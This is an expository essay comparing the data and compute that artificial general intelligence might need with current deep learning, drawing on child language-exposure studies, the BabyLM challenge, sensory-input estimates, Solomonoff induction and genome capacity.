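# How much data and compute artificial general intelligence would need compared with current deep learning

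## The quantities being compared and the possible answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Writers define the term differently, so some disputes over how much data and compute AGI would need are partly disputes over what counts as AGI. No system yet built is accepted by everyone as AGI, so researchers base their estimates on people and on the large neural networks of current deep learning.

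Language models are trained on far more language than a person takes in while growing up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word.) He estimates that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is true only near the top of his range. For a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, a size one developer has published, the ratio is about 165,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

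The gap between how much data humans and machines need to learn does not by itself establish any of the conclusions people draw from it, because most of those conclusions are about compute. Some people conclude that a far more efficient way of learning exists and that someone will find it. Others conclude that AGI will take far more resources than anyone has yet used, or that machines can match human data efficiency only by using more compute.

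### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters, which people often liken to synapses, the connections between brain cells. Training starts with random parameter values. The computer feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how far those probabilities were from the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The computer uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to more text. The individual steps are simple additions and multiplications, as Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) explains for general readers. Training is expensive because it requires so many of them.

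Developers call this first phase pretraining. Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model by running the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outcomes instead of training it to imitate examples. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used all these phases to train its latest models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fine-tuned separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, improved each with RL, and then trained a single model to imitate the experts.

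Dwarkesh describes reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data, in which the developer uses compute to generate attempts, finds the good ones and trains the model to predict them. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. The model must also start with some chance of reaching the right answer, or there is nothing to reward. He thinks this is why companies also need so many worked examples from human experts.

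### Data, training compute, running compute and energy

Training data is the material a learner receives. Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little of it the learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The comparison between children and language models concerns only data efficiency.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce a trained model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* describes as single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions on numbers that can hold fractions. Compute efficiency is how little compute a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Published figures for training compute usually cover only part of the total. Those from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, count the final training run and leave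 out the experiments that came before it. Including those experiments can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but probably more compute to develop.

Running compute is the rate at which a finished model must calculate to operate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). It is easy to confuse with training compute, which is a total measured in FLOP. An estimate of how fast the brain computes is a figure for running compute, and it has to be multiplied by the time the brain spends learning to give even a rough figure for training compute. A model can be cheap to run and very expensive to train, which is often what a company wants, since it pays for training once but pays to run the model for every customer.

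Energy use differs from compute because it also depends on the hardware. Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, while Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Compute can grow faster than energy use because newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of electricity. Similarly, the brain's power use of about 20 watts does not show that it does little computing, since nerve cells may do more computation per unit of energy than chips do.

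### Why less data need not mean less compute

A standard rule of thumb links three of the numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The rule ignores some of the work a model does to relate distant parts of a long text, so it underestimates compute for models that train on very long documents, but it is accurate enough for others. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, the rule then implies 15.6 trillion tokens, which is the corpus size Meta reported.

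DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good worked example because DeepSeek published both inputs. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, so only 49 billion parameters act on any one token. The rule uses this smaller number as N. With 33 trillion tokens, training compute is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overestimate it by a factor of more than thirty.

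If a better learner needs only a tenth of the text, and the model stays the same size and reads everything once, compute also falls to a tenth. But D counts every token processed, including repeats, so reading the same text ten times takes ten times as much compute as reading it once. The table shows variations on this example, assuming that the real model read each token once. Its last two rows describe an imaginary learner with about as much text as a person gets and 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the count Dwarkesh uses for the brain.

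| Case | Active parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes over the text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Same model, a tenth of the text | 49 billion | 3.3 trillion | 1 | 9.7 × 10²³ |
| Ten times the model, a tenth of the text | 490 billion | 3.3 trillion | 1 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, with rereading | 490 billion | 3.3 trillion | 10 | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
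| Brain-sized model, human-sized text | 100 trillion | 330 million | 1 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| The same, with heavy rereading | 100 trillion | 330 million | 5,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁶ |

The imaginary learner uses 100,000 times less text than DeepSeek's model in both rows, but its compute is about 2 percent of DeepSeek's in one row and about a hundred times DeepSeek's in the other. A claim about data therefore implies a claim about compute only if the learner's size and the amount of work it does on each example are also specified. These figures don't show that such a network would learn much from 330 million tokens. According to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data or compute, extra parameters can make up for missing text only to a limited extent.

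Companies have had little reason to look for ways to train on less data. As long as fresh text is plentiful, a developer with a fixed compute budget aims for compute-optimal training, the split of that budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss, and this requires a great deal of data. Current models therefore use so much data partly because it was easy to get, and the corpus sizes below are poor evidence of the minimum a network needs.

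### How large training runs are now

The newest published estimate of training compute for a leading model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale puts it at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. Parekh (2026) gives the same number in the newsletter post *AI*, crediting a New York Times feature of 15 October 2026. Epoch AI has named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its summary gives no figure for Astra.

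All of these are outside estimates, because the companies do not disclose the details. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for models that reason at length before they answer, which now include most frontier models. A twofold difference between two published figures may therefore reflect only estimation error. The roughly fiftyfold increase from GPT-4 in 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) to Astra is probably real. That increase amounts to growth of three or four times a year, somewhat slower than the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI finds for the frontier since 2020.

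Published corpus sizes come mainly from developers who release their models, and these developers don't do the largest training runs. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The pretraining mix in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models, includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which software generated for training. Synthetic text complicates the accounting of data and compute because generating it takes compute. A token count that includes it also doesn't measure how much human writing the model learned from.

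### The possible answers

Whether AGI would need "more" or "less" compute depends on the baseline, and people use two. One is the largest training run so far, around 10²⁷ FLOP. The other is the unknown amount that today's methods would need if developers kept scaling them until they reached AGI. Someone can consistently expect AGI to take a hundred times more compute than GPT-6 Astra and a hundred times less than today's methods would require. Many arguments on this subject are between people using different baselines.

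Measured against the largest current runs, there are four answers worth taking seriously.

- **Less data and less compute.** The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects this. He thinks the brain learns by a method that AI researchers have yet to discover, and he guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough for human-level AGI, training included.
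- **Less data but more compute.** A learner can get more out of each experience by working on it longer. It might reread and rewrite its texts, or practise inside a world model, which is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. Real examples become fewer and the computing per example goes up, possibly by more than enough to cancel the saving.
- **More of both.** Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast of 2020 is the best-known worked version. Most of its scenarios put the compute needed, with the algorithms of that year, far above any run to date, and in several of them the data requirement grows along with the model.
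- **Today's methods, scaled up.** This is the working bet of the leading AI companies, as Dwarkesh describes it: use RL and fine-tuning to cover the common tasks of office work, and automate AI research itself.

The last two answers differ in degree, since scaling today's methods also means using more compute than now. At Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would grow past 10²⁹ in three years. The two answers disagree about whether AGI is within reach of the growth that companies can pay for or many orders of magnitude beyond it. Byrnes and someone who expects heavy rehearsal can both accept that machines will one day learn from as little data as people do, but they disagree about whether the method that reduces the data needed also reduces the compute.

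### First and later systems, new and experienced learners

The meaning of an estimate also depends on whether it refers to the first AGI or to the refined versions that follow it. Researchers measure improvement in training methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter essay that if such gains come quickly, the first AGI could itself need much less compute than today's methods imply, and that if they are easy to copy, other developers will catch up soon afterwards.

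Followers can also train a model to imitate the leader's, a technique called distillation. The essay's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it imitated while using about 3 percent of the training compute. Someone had to train the original model first, so we can infer little from this saving about how much compute a first system would need.

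The first AGI might therefore need far more data and compute than its successors. According to Dwarkesh, AI companies are more or less counting on using systems that need a lot of data to automate AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. If that works, the people who say AGI needs vast data and the people who say it needs little could both be right, about different systems. He leaves open whether systems without human-like sample efficiency can do that research.

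The other distinction is between learning from scratch and learning one more task. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but only after about sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching traffic. The teenager therefore starts with a rich prior, which is what a learner assumes before seeing data from the task, while a network with random parameters has almost none. It is fairer to compare the teenager with a pretrained model, which can often pick up an invented notation from a single example.

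Dwarkesh thinks a large gap remains even after this correction. He argues that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. His evidence is mostly the job listings of the firms that supply such data and their revenues of billions of dollars a year. This shows how much companies buy, which may be well above the minimum a model needs. He says himself that they can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" because they spread the cost of training one model over billions of sessions.

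## How much language a child hears and how much a model reads

### Counting the words around a child

To measure how much language a child hears, researchers put a small recorder called LENA in the pocket of the child's vest for most of a day, and software estimates how many words adults spoke nearby. For *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (2017), Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of 329 children from English-speaking families, aged 2 to 48 months. Their counts come to a few million adult words a year per child.

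In a smaller study, *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds had an average of 17,267 adult words a day spoken around them, or 6.3 million a year. At that rate, a child would hear about 82 million words in thirteen years. The daily count ranged from 4,228 words in the quietest home to 34,418 in the most talkative, which would give thirteen-year totals of about 20 million to 163 million.

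Extrapolating from a toddler's day to thirteen years is crude, since older children are awake for longer, go to school and learn to read. The recorder picks up only adult speech within about ten feet, whether or not the adult is talking to the child, according to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year of life?*. The adult word count excludes other children's speech and, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains, television and other devices. In a check on 70 hours of audio, the software agreed with human transcribers about adult words 82 percent of the time. None of this matters much for the comparison, because the model reads thousands of times as many words as the child hears.

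Other estimates are similar. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child gets, use a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites about 50 million words by age five, when children's handling of syntax is already close to an adult's. That would take about 27,000 words a day, which is high compared with the recordings but within their range. The figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood comes from Dwarkesh, who assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, would take a little over eleven hours a day for eighteen years.

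### Why published ratios run from thousands to a million

Estimates of the ratio differ mostly because they use different figures for how much text a model trains on. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and corpora have grown about a hundredfold since. The table divides four corpus sizes by three human word counts, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The last column uses 200 trillion tokens, which is within the range Dwarkesh gives for frontier models, but no developer has confirmed that figure.

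| Human count | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Llama 3.1-405B (15.6 trillion) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion) | Assumed frontier model (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million words, by age 5 | 4,500 | 234,000 | 495,000 | 3 million |
| 100 million words, by age 13 | 2,250 | 117,000 | 248,000 | 1.5 million |
| 200 million tokens, by adulthood | 1,500 | 78,000 | 165,000 | 1 million |

Models whose developers have published the size of their training data read roughly 100,000 to 500,000 times as much language as a child hears. Choosing a different age for the child changes this ratio by a factor of three at most. Estimates in the thousands are probably based on a model from 2020, and estimates of a million rely on guesses about the size of an undisclosed corpus.

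All these ratios compare how much language each learner took in, which may be very different from how much it needed. A frontier model learns dozens of languages, many programming languages and more facts than any person knows, so a large part of its training text is unrelated to matching a thirteen-year-old's command of language. To find out how much text a network needs to reach that level, researchers have to train networks on limited amounts of text and test what they learn.

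### Training on a child's ration of text

BabyLM, which began in 2023, does this. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 edition, keeps the two standard tracks. Strict allows under 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows under 10 million. The organisers supply a corpus of children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and transcribed speech, some of it from conversations with children. Entrants may also build their own corpus.

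Early editions of the BabyLM Challenge let entrants train on the same text as many times as they liked. The organisers noticed in 2024 that more passes gave better models, which favoured teams with more computers. Hundreds of passes are also unrealistic, because few children hear the same sentence that often. So in 2025 the organisers capped the total number of words a model could read, counting repeats, at 1 billion for the larger corpus and 100 million for the smaller (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The cap still applies, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

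This limits training compute only loosely, though Charpentier and colleagues describe it as a compute limit. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules cap the number of words and passes but not FLOP, so a team can still use a bigger network or do more calculation on each word. In practice the runs are tiny. One of the organisers' 2025 models has 120 million parameters and processes about 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats. By the rule C = 6 × N × D, training it takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about eight million times less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

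The most common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right when it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the results that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and the majority answer of a group scores 96 percent.

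On this evidence, a network can come close to human grammar with about as many words as a child hears. But GPT-BERT won in 2024, when the rules did not limit rereading, and a third of its training text was Cosmopedia, textbook-style material written by a much larger language model. Also, BLiMP covers common constructions that appear in almost any text. On PoSH-Bench, which tests rarer constructions that linguists argue about, a standard GPT-2 network trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

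This last result seems more informative to me than the near miss on BLiMP, because children learn to form questions from roughly this much language. Bazin and colleagues found the same pattern across studies, where going from 10 million to 100 million words helped less than one would expect and did little for constructions that a model was already failing on.

### What the small models lack

Grammar is the part of language that models learn best from a small corpus. Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta that was trained on trillions of tokens. This mostly shows that the extra training data does little to improve scores on this test. On GLUE, a set of tasks in reading comprehension, paraphrase and inference, every entry scored below both Llama and people.

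The gap is widest for knowledge of the world. EWoK tests everyday facts about objects, places and people, and guessing scores 50 percent. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best EWoK score on the Strict leaderboard was 59.54, from a model that ranked sixth or seventh of 55 overall. A model may learn a point of word order from one sentence about keys and drawers, but if it has never seen a drawer, it needs many such sentences to learn what drawers are for. Entrants have noticed this gap, and the overall winner of a sister competition with 18 teams put 6.76 million words of facts into a training mixture of 93 million words, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

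Models trained on as little language as a child hears also lack an ability that matters more for AGI, which is picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Large models can do this. The BabyLM organisers wanted to use this ability to test models, but gave up because it does not emerge reliably on so little data. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the internal machinery for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 20 to 40 times what a thirteen-year-old has heard, though a thirteen-year-old has been learning from single examples for years. A frontier corpus is several thousand times larger still, so most of a frontier model's training data serves some other purpose.

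The small models don't learn in the same order as children, either. One BabyLM test compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. The correlation was negative for the official 2026 GPT-2 baseline, and there was no reliable correlation for one of the two high-ranking relational-attention models. A few designs do better on this test, including the 2025 winner for human-likeness on the smaller corpus.

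### Which methods helped and which did not

The most popular idea in the competition has been curriculum learning, which means giving the model easy text first and harder text later, as parents and schools do, but the results have mostly been disappointing. Entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth, and Bazin and colleagues find no consistent gain from any of these. Ordering examples by how much they influence the model's predictions does have a substantial effect, though nobody claims that parents teach this way. Some entries did well with a curriculum, including a compact model that was one of the top Chinese entries.

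Training networks on conversation with children has not helped much either. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If children learned efficiently because adults talk to them in a simple, repetitive way, we would expect networks to benefit from such speech too, unless the benefit depends on something missing from the transcripts.

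Changing the network or its training task did work. GPT-BERT combines ordinary next-word prediction with a fill-in-the-blank exercise, in which the model predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. The 2025 winner on language tasks in Strict-Small hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. The Strict winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. But progress was slow. The diffusion model averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new cap as a baseline, got 63.0.

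Charpentier and colleagues also found no strong relation between training compute and score in the two text-only tracks. This is weak evidence because those tracks had only 22 models, all with different designs, and nobody varied compute while holding everything else fixed.

The interaction track, new in 2025, tested whether a model learns more from a teacher than from passive reading. The student model could see at most 100 million words from outside and write at most 100 million of its own. In the winning entry, the student completed stories, a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning used the grades to train the student. This entry scored 54.4 on the language tasks, against 54.1 for the organisers' interactive baseline, and entries in the plain text tracks generally did better. The word limits also understate the data behind the student's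 training, because they exclude the trillions of tokens used to train the teacher.

The 2026 results have the same loophole. BabyLM has folded interaction and images into the standard tracks and added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the multilingual track when it was submitted. It beat the baseline by 11 points by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text, and by using a larger network that reads single characters. The model stays within its word limit, but those words came from a model trained on vastly more text. The method is useful to developers, but the result is weak evidence about how little data a learner needs from scratch.

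These papers appeared before the final results for 2026. ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* lists the meeting for 28 October. The partial results show no large improvement in grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the Strict track on 6 May was 80.75 percent. That is lower than GPT-BERT's score two years earlier.

### Counting what a child sees

A transcript leaves out nearly all of a child's other sensory input. A child who hears the word "cup" can usually see or feel a cup at the same time. If that input counts as data, comparing word counts is unfair, and children may take in more data than language models do.

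The AI researcher Yann LeCun put numbers on this in lecture slides from 2024. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, over the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake:

2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, stored at 2 bytes each, is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has received 57 times as much data.

More accurate estimates of what the eyes send to the brain reduce the child's lead over the model. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through about a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, whereas LeCun assumed 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see almost the same scene, so the second might add 20 percent to the total instead of doubling it. At the resulting rate of 12 million bits a second,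 a child would receive 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, after about 200 million waking seconds.

The estimate for text also needs correcting. The largest published corpora now hold about 40 trillion tokens. A token takes up two bytes on a disk but contains only about 4 bits of information, assuming four characters per token and one bit per character of English. A corpus of that size therefore contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The twelve-year-old's total is 15 times as large. Under the same assumptions, the four-year-old's is only about four times as large.

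A child's eyes probably deliver more information than a frontier text corpus holds, but the margin is much smaller than LeCun's inputs imply. It may be smaller still, because a child spends hours looking at the same rooms and this calculation counts every second as new information. Many frontier models also train on images, which should count toward their total.

Dwarkesh gives a much lower estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the sensory data from birth to adulthood. If the true figure were 100 billion, DeepSeek's text corpus would be 330 times as large. At 4 bits per token, the retinal estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert a second of sight into a number of words. A total in bits also doesn't measure how much of the sensory data helps anyone learn to reason.

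### The argument from blindness and deafness

Evidence from people born blind avoids the need for an exchange rate between sensory data and text. Dwarkesh argues that blind and deaf people may lack abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens cannot explain human intelligence. He adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading develop general intelligence with far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Steven Byrnes extends the argument to people who are both deaf and blind.

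How much this proves depends on how much information the other senses carry. Byrnes thinks sight makes up more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory input, though he gives the figure from memory and calls the method of counting controversial. If he is right, a child born blind receives less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus, and the claim that children learn from more data than models does not hold for that child. A rough high estimate is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together carry about as much information as sight. A blind child would then receive 15 times as much information as the corpus contains.

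The argument rules out the strong version of the sensory objection, that people are intelligent because of how much they see, but it does not show that a learner could do without senses altogether. A deafblind child can still learn through touch, for example by picking up a cup and finding that it is full when it spills. The child also chooses what to explore next and gets a response from the object or person. Language models get none of this in pretraining. A small amount of experience gained by exploring could teach a learner more than a large amount received passively, and counting bits or words would not measure that difference.

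BabyLM's attempts to add such experience have been too limited to settle the question. Its image track combined text with captioned pictures, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. The only 2025 entry scored 49.0 on the language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. Charpentier and colleagues suspect the track's design was the cause, since entrants had to use image data that another network had already processed. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for seeing and handling real objects.

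### A model trained on one child's recordings

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Vong and colleagues trained a neural network in a situation closer to a child's, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 percent of his waking time. The network started without any knowledge of language or images. It was given video frames with transcripts of what adults were saying at that moment, and learned to distinguish matching pairs of frames and utterances from mismatched ones.

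The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's world and had it choose the picture that matched the word. It chose correctly about 62 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. For some words, it could also recognise objects in pictures unlike any it had trained on.

This is good evidence that a generic network can connect names to things from a very small amount of ordinary experience, which a text-only model cannot do with any amount of text. But the test covered only common nouns for visible things, a small part of what the child was learning. By his second birthday, he was also starting to combine words and use them to get what he wanted.

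## How far inherited knowledge can replace data

The network that learned from one child's recordings started with random parameters, while the child started with a brain that evolution had been shaping for hundreds of millions of years. Many people explain the data gap by arguing that evolution did our pretraining, so a fair count of human data would include what our ancestors lived through. Whether this explanation works depends on how much data a learner can save by starting with good assumptions, which mathematicians have worked out exactly for an ideal learner.

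### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of symbols by considering every computer program that might be producing it. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. The method predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. When the symbol arrives, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the symbol, so a program that gave it zero probability ends up with zero weight.

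Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the data source, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. For sequences of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff's bound takes this form in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

M is the probability that the predictor gives to a 0 at a given step, and μ is the true probability. E averages over the sequences the source might produce, and Σ adds over all the steps. The sequence is endless but the limit on the sum depends only on K, so the errors must shrink toward zero, and their total is small when the source is simple.

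For example, suppose a sequence follows one of 1,024 possible rules, each of which takes ten bits to write down. The predictor goes with the majority of the rules that fit the data so far, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Ten mistakes would leave only the right rule, so the predictor makes at most ten, however long the sequence is. Similarly, the full predictor makes on the order of K mistakes when the source follows a fixed rule, according to *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005).

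The predictor needs little data because it does an impossible amount of computing. A rule of 100 bits is about as long as thirteen typed characters, but there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of that length. Spending one operation on each would take more than a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. There is also no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce another symbol, so no machine can calculate the predictor's answers exactly, and anyone using the method has to approximate it.

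However well a model learns, it has to see arbitrary facts to know them. A list of a million random seven-digit telephone numbers, for example, holds about 23 million bits of information, and no program much shorter than that can print it. The training data for frontier models is full of names, dates and prices that nobody could work out from general principles.

A learner should not have to see the same information often. Chernov and Hutter describe a source that shows the same random picture repeatedly. The original bound on prediction errors grows with K, the number of bits needed to describe the source. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take 6.3 million bits, so the bound allows millions of errors, but anyone who has seen the picture a few times will expect it again. Their refined bound replaces K with the number of bits needed to describe the source given the data already seen,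 plus a small correction. After one picture, almost nothing is left to describe. Knowledge that a learner has from birth also shortens what remains to be described, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Solomonoff's predictor starts with the assumption that short programs are more likely than long ones. Some assumption is necessary, because if every continuation of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 were equally likely, the next symbol would be 0 half the time and no method could beat a coin toss. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) summarises the result as saying that no completely general learning algorithm can exist, because every learner does badly on some kind of data.

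The no free lunch theorems show that a learner needs assumptions, but not that AGI needs a large stock of built-in knowledge. The theorems give equal weight to every possible sequence, and nearly all possible sequences are noise. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real problems are very different. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they share a lot of structure, that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit this structure, and that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from simple data. Such a preference is an assumption, but it takes little built-in knowledge.

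Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a different limit, which applies to predictors that a computer can run. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction as the next term. The predictor is then wrong at every step, and the program is hardly longer than the predictor. So every simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence. More data or computing time wouldn't help, since the proof already allows unlimited amounts of both.

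The result is less discouraging for AGI than it sounds, because it is about learning every simple sequence, including those an opponent designs using the predictor's code. Legg also shows that very simple predictors can learn sequences vastly more complex than themselves, such as a long random string that keeps repeating. So although a short program can't learn every simple sequence, it might still be able to learn what people learn about the world. The human genome gives a rough upper limit on how long such a program needs to be, since a baby that grows from one can learn these things with a normal upbringing.

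### What fits in a genome

The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, so it takes 2 bits to store, and the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. An old compact disc holds roughly as much (*Lost in translation*). Dwarkesh's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each base pair. The instructions for the brain share the genome with those for the rest of the body.

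DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome, and at 16 bits about four thousand times. Zador counts 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections in the human brain. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room for a complete wiring diagram.

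Human DNA therefore does not encode trained weights or anything like a finished adult brain. The size comparison makes this argument look a little stronger than it is, because engineers can often compress trained networks heavily. But much of what people know is also too recent or too local to have been inherited. For example, a baby adopted into a Finnish family learns Finnish, whatever language its ancestors spoke.

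Inheritance could save an animal a lot of data even if it passes on little information. The animal can inherit a better way of learning, and the description of a learning method can be very short however much data the method saves.

To learn to add two ten-digit numbers, a learner that can only memorise answers has to see all 10²⁰ possible pairs. A learner that starts out inclined to work column by column from the right, and to pass something along to the next column, needs only 200 cases, which cover each pair of digits with and without a carry. This inclination can be described in one sentence, and it cuts the data needed by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁷.

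Solomonoff's predictor would gain almost nothing from the same hint. This ideal learner already considers every rule and would soon settle on the carrying rule by itself, so a 1,000-bit hint can shorten its description of the source by only about 1,000 bits. Brains and neural networks can't search every rule, so a good hint saves them data and computing that they might have used without ever finding the right one. The genome's 6 billion bits therefore limit the length of the human recipe, but we can infer almost nothing from that limit about how much data the recipe saves.

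Dwarkesh accepts part of this. He thinks evolution may have found good hyperparameters (settings that control how a network learns) and loss functions, while the equivalent of parameter training still happens within a lifetime. But he argues that catching up with evolution can't explain why models still need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. This is a good objection to the idea that people inherit a stock of knowledge, but it doesn't apply to an inherited learning method, which would keep working in adults.

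### Instincts and wiring rules

Zador argues that most animal behaviour depends little on clever learning of any kind. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A better learning algorithm seems unlikely to explain that.

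In Zador's account, the genome holds rules for wiring up the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a simple grid of any size. Better rules give an animal its instincts and a structure that helps it learn quickly. When young rats first explore an open space, their brains form a map of it straight away. The ability to make maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat has been. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may even help, by favouring general rules that work in many parts of the brain. A bigger genome was possible, since one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

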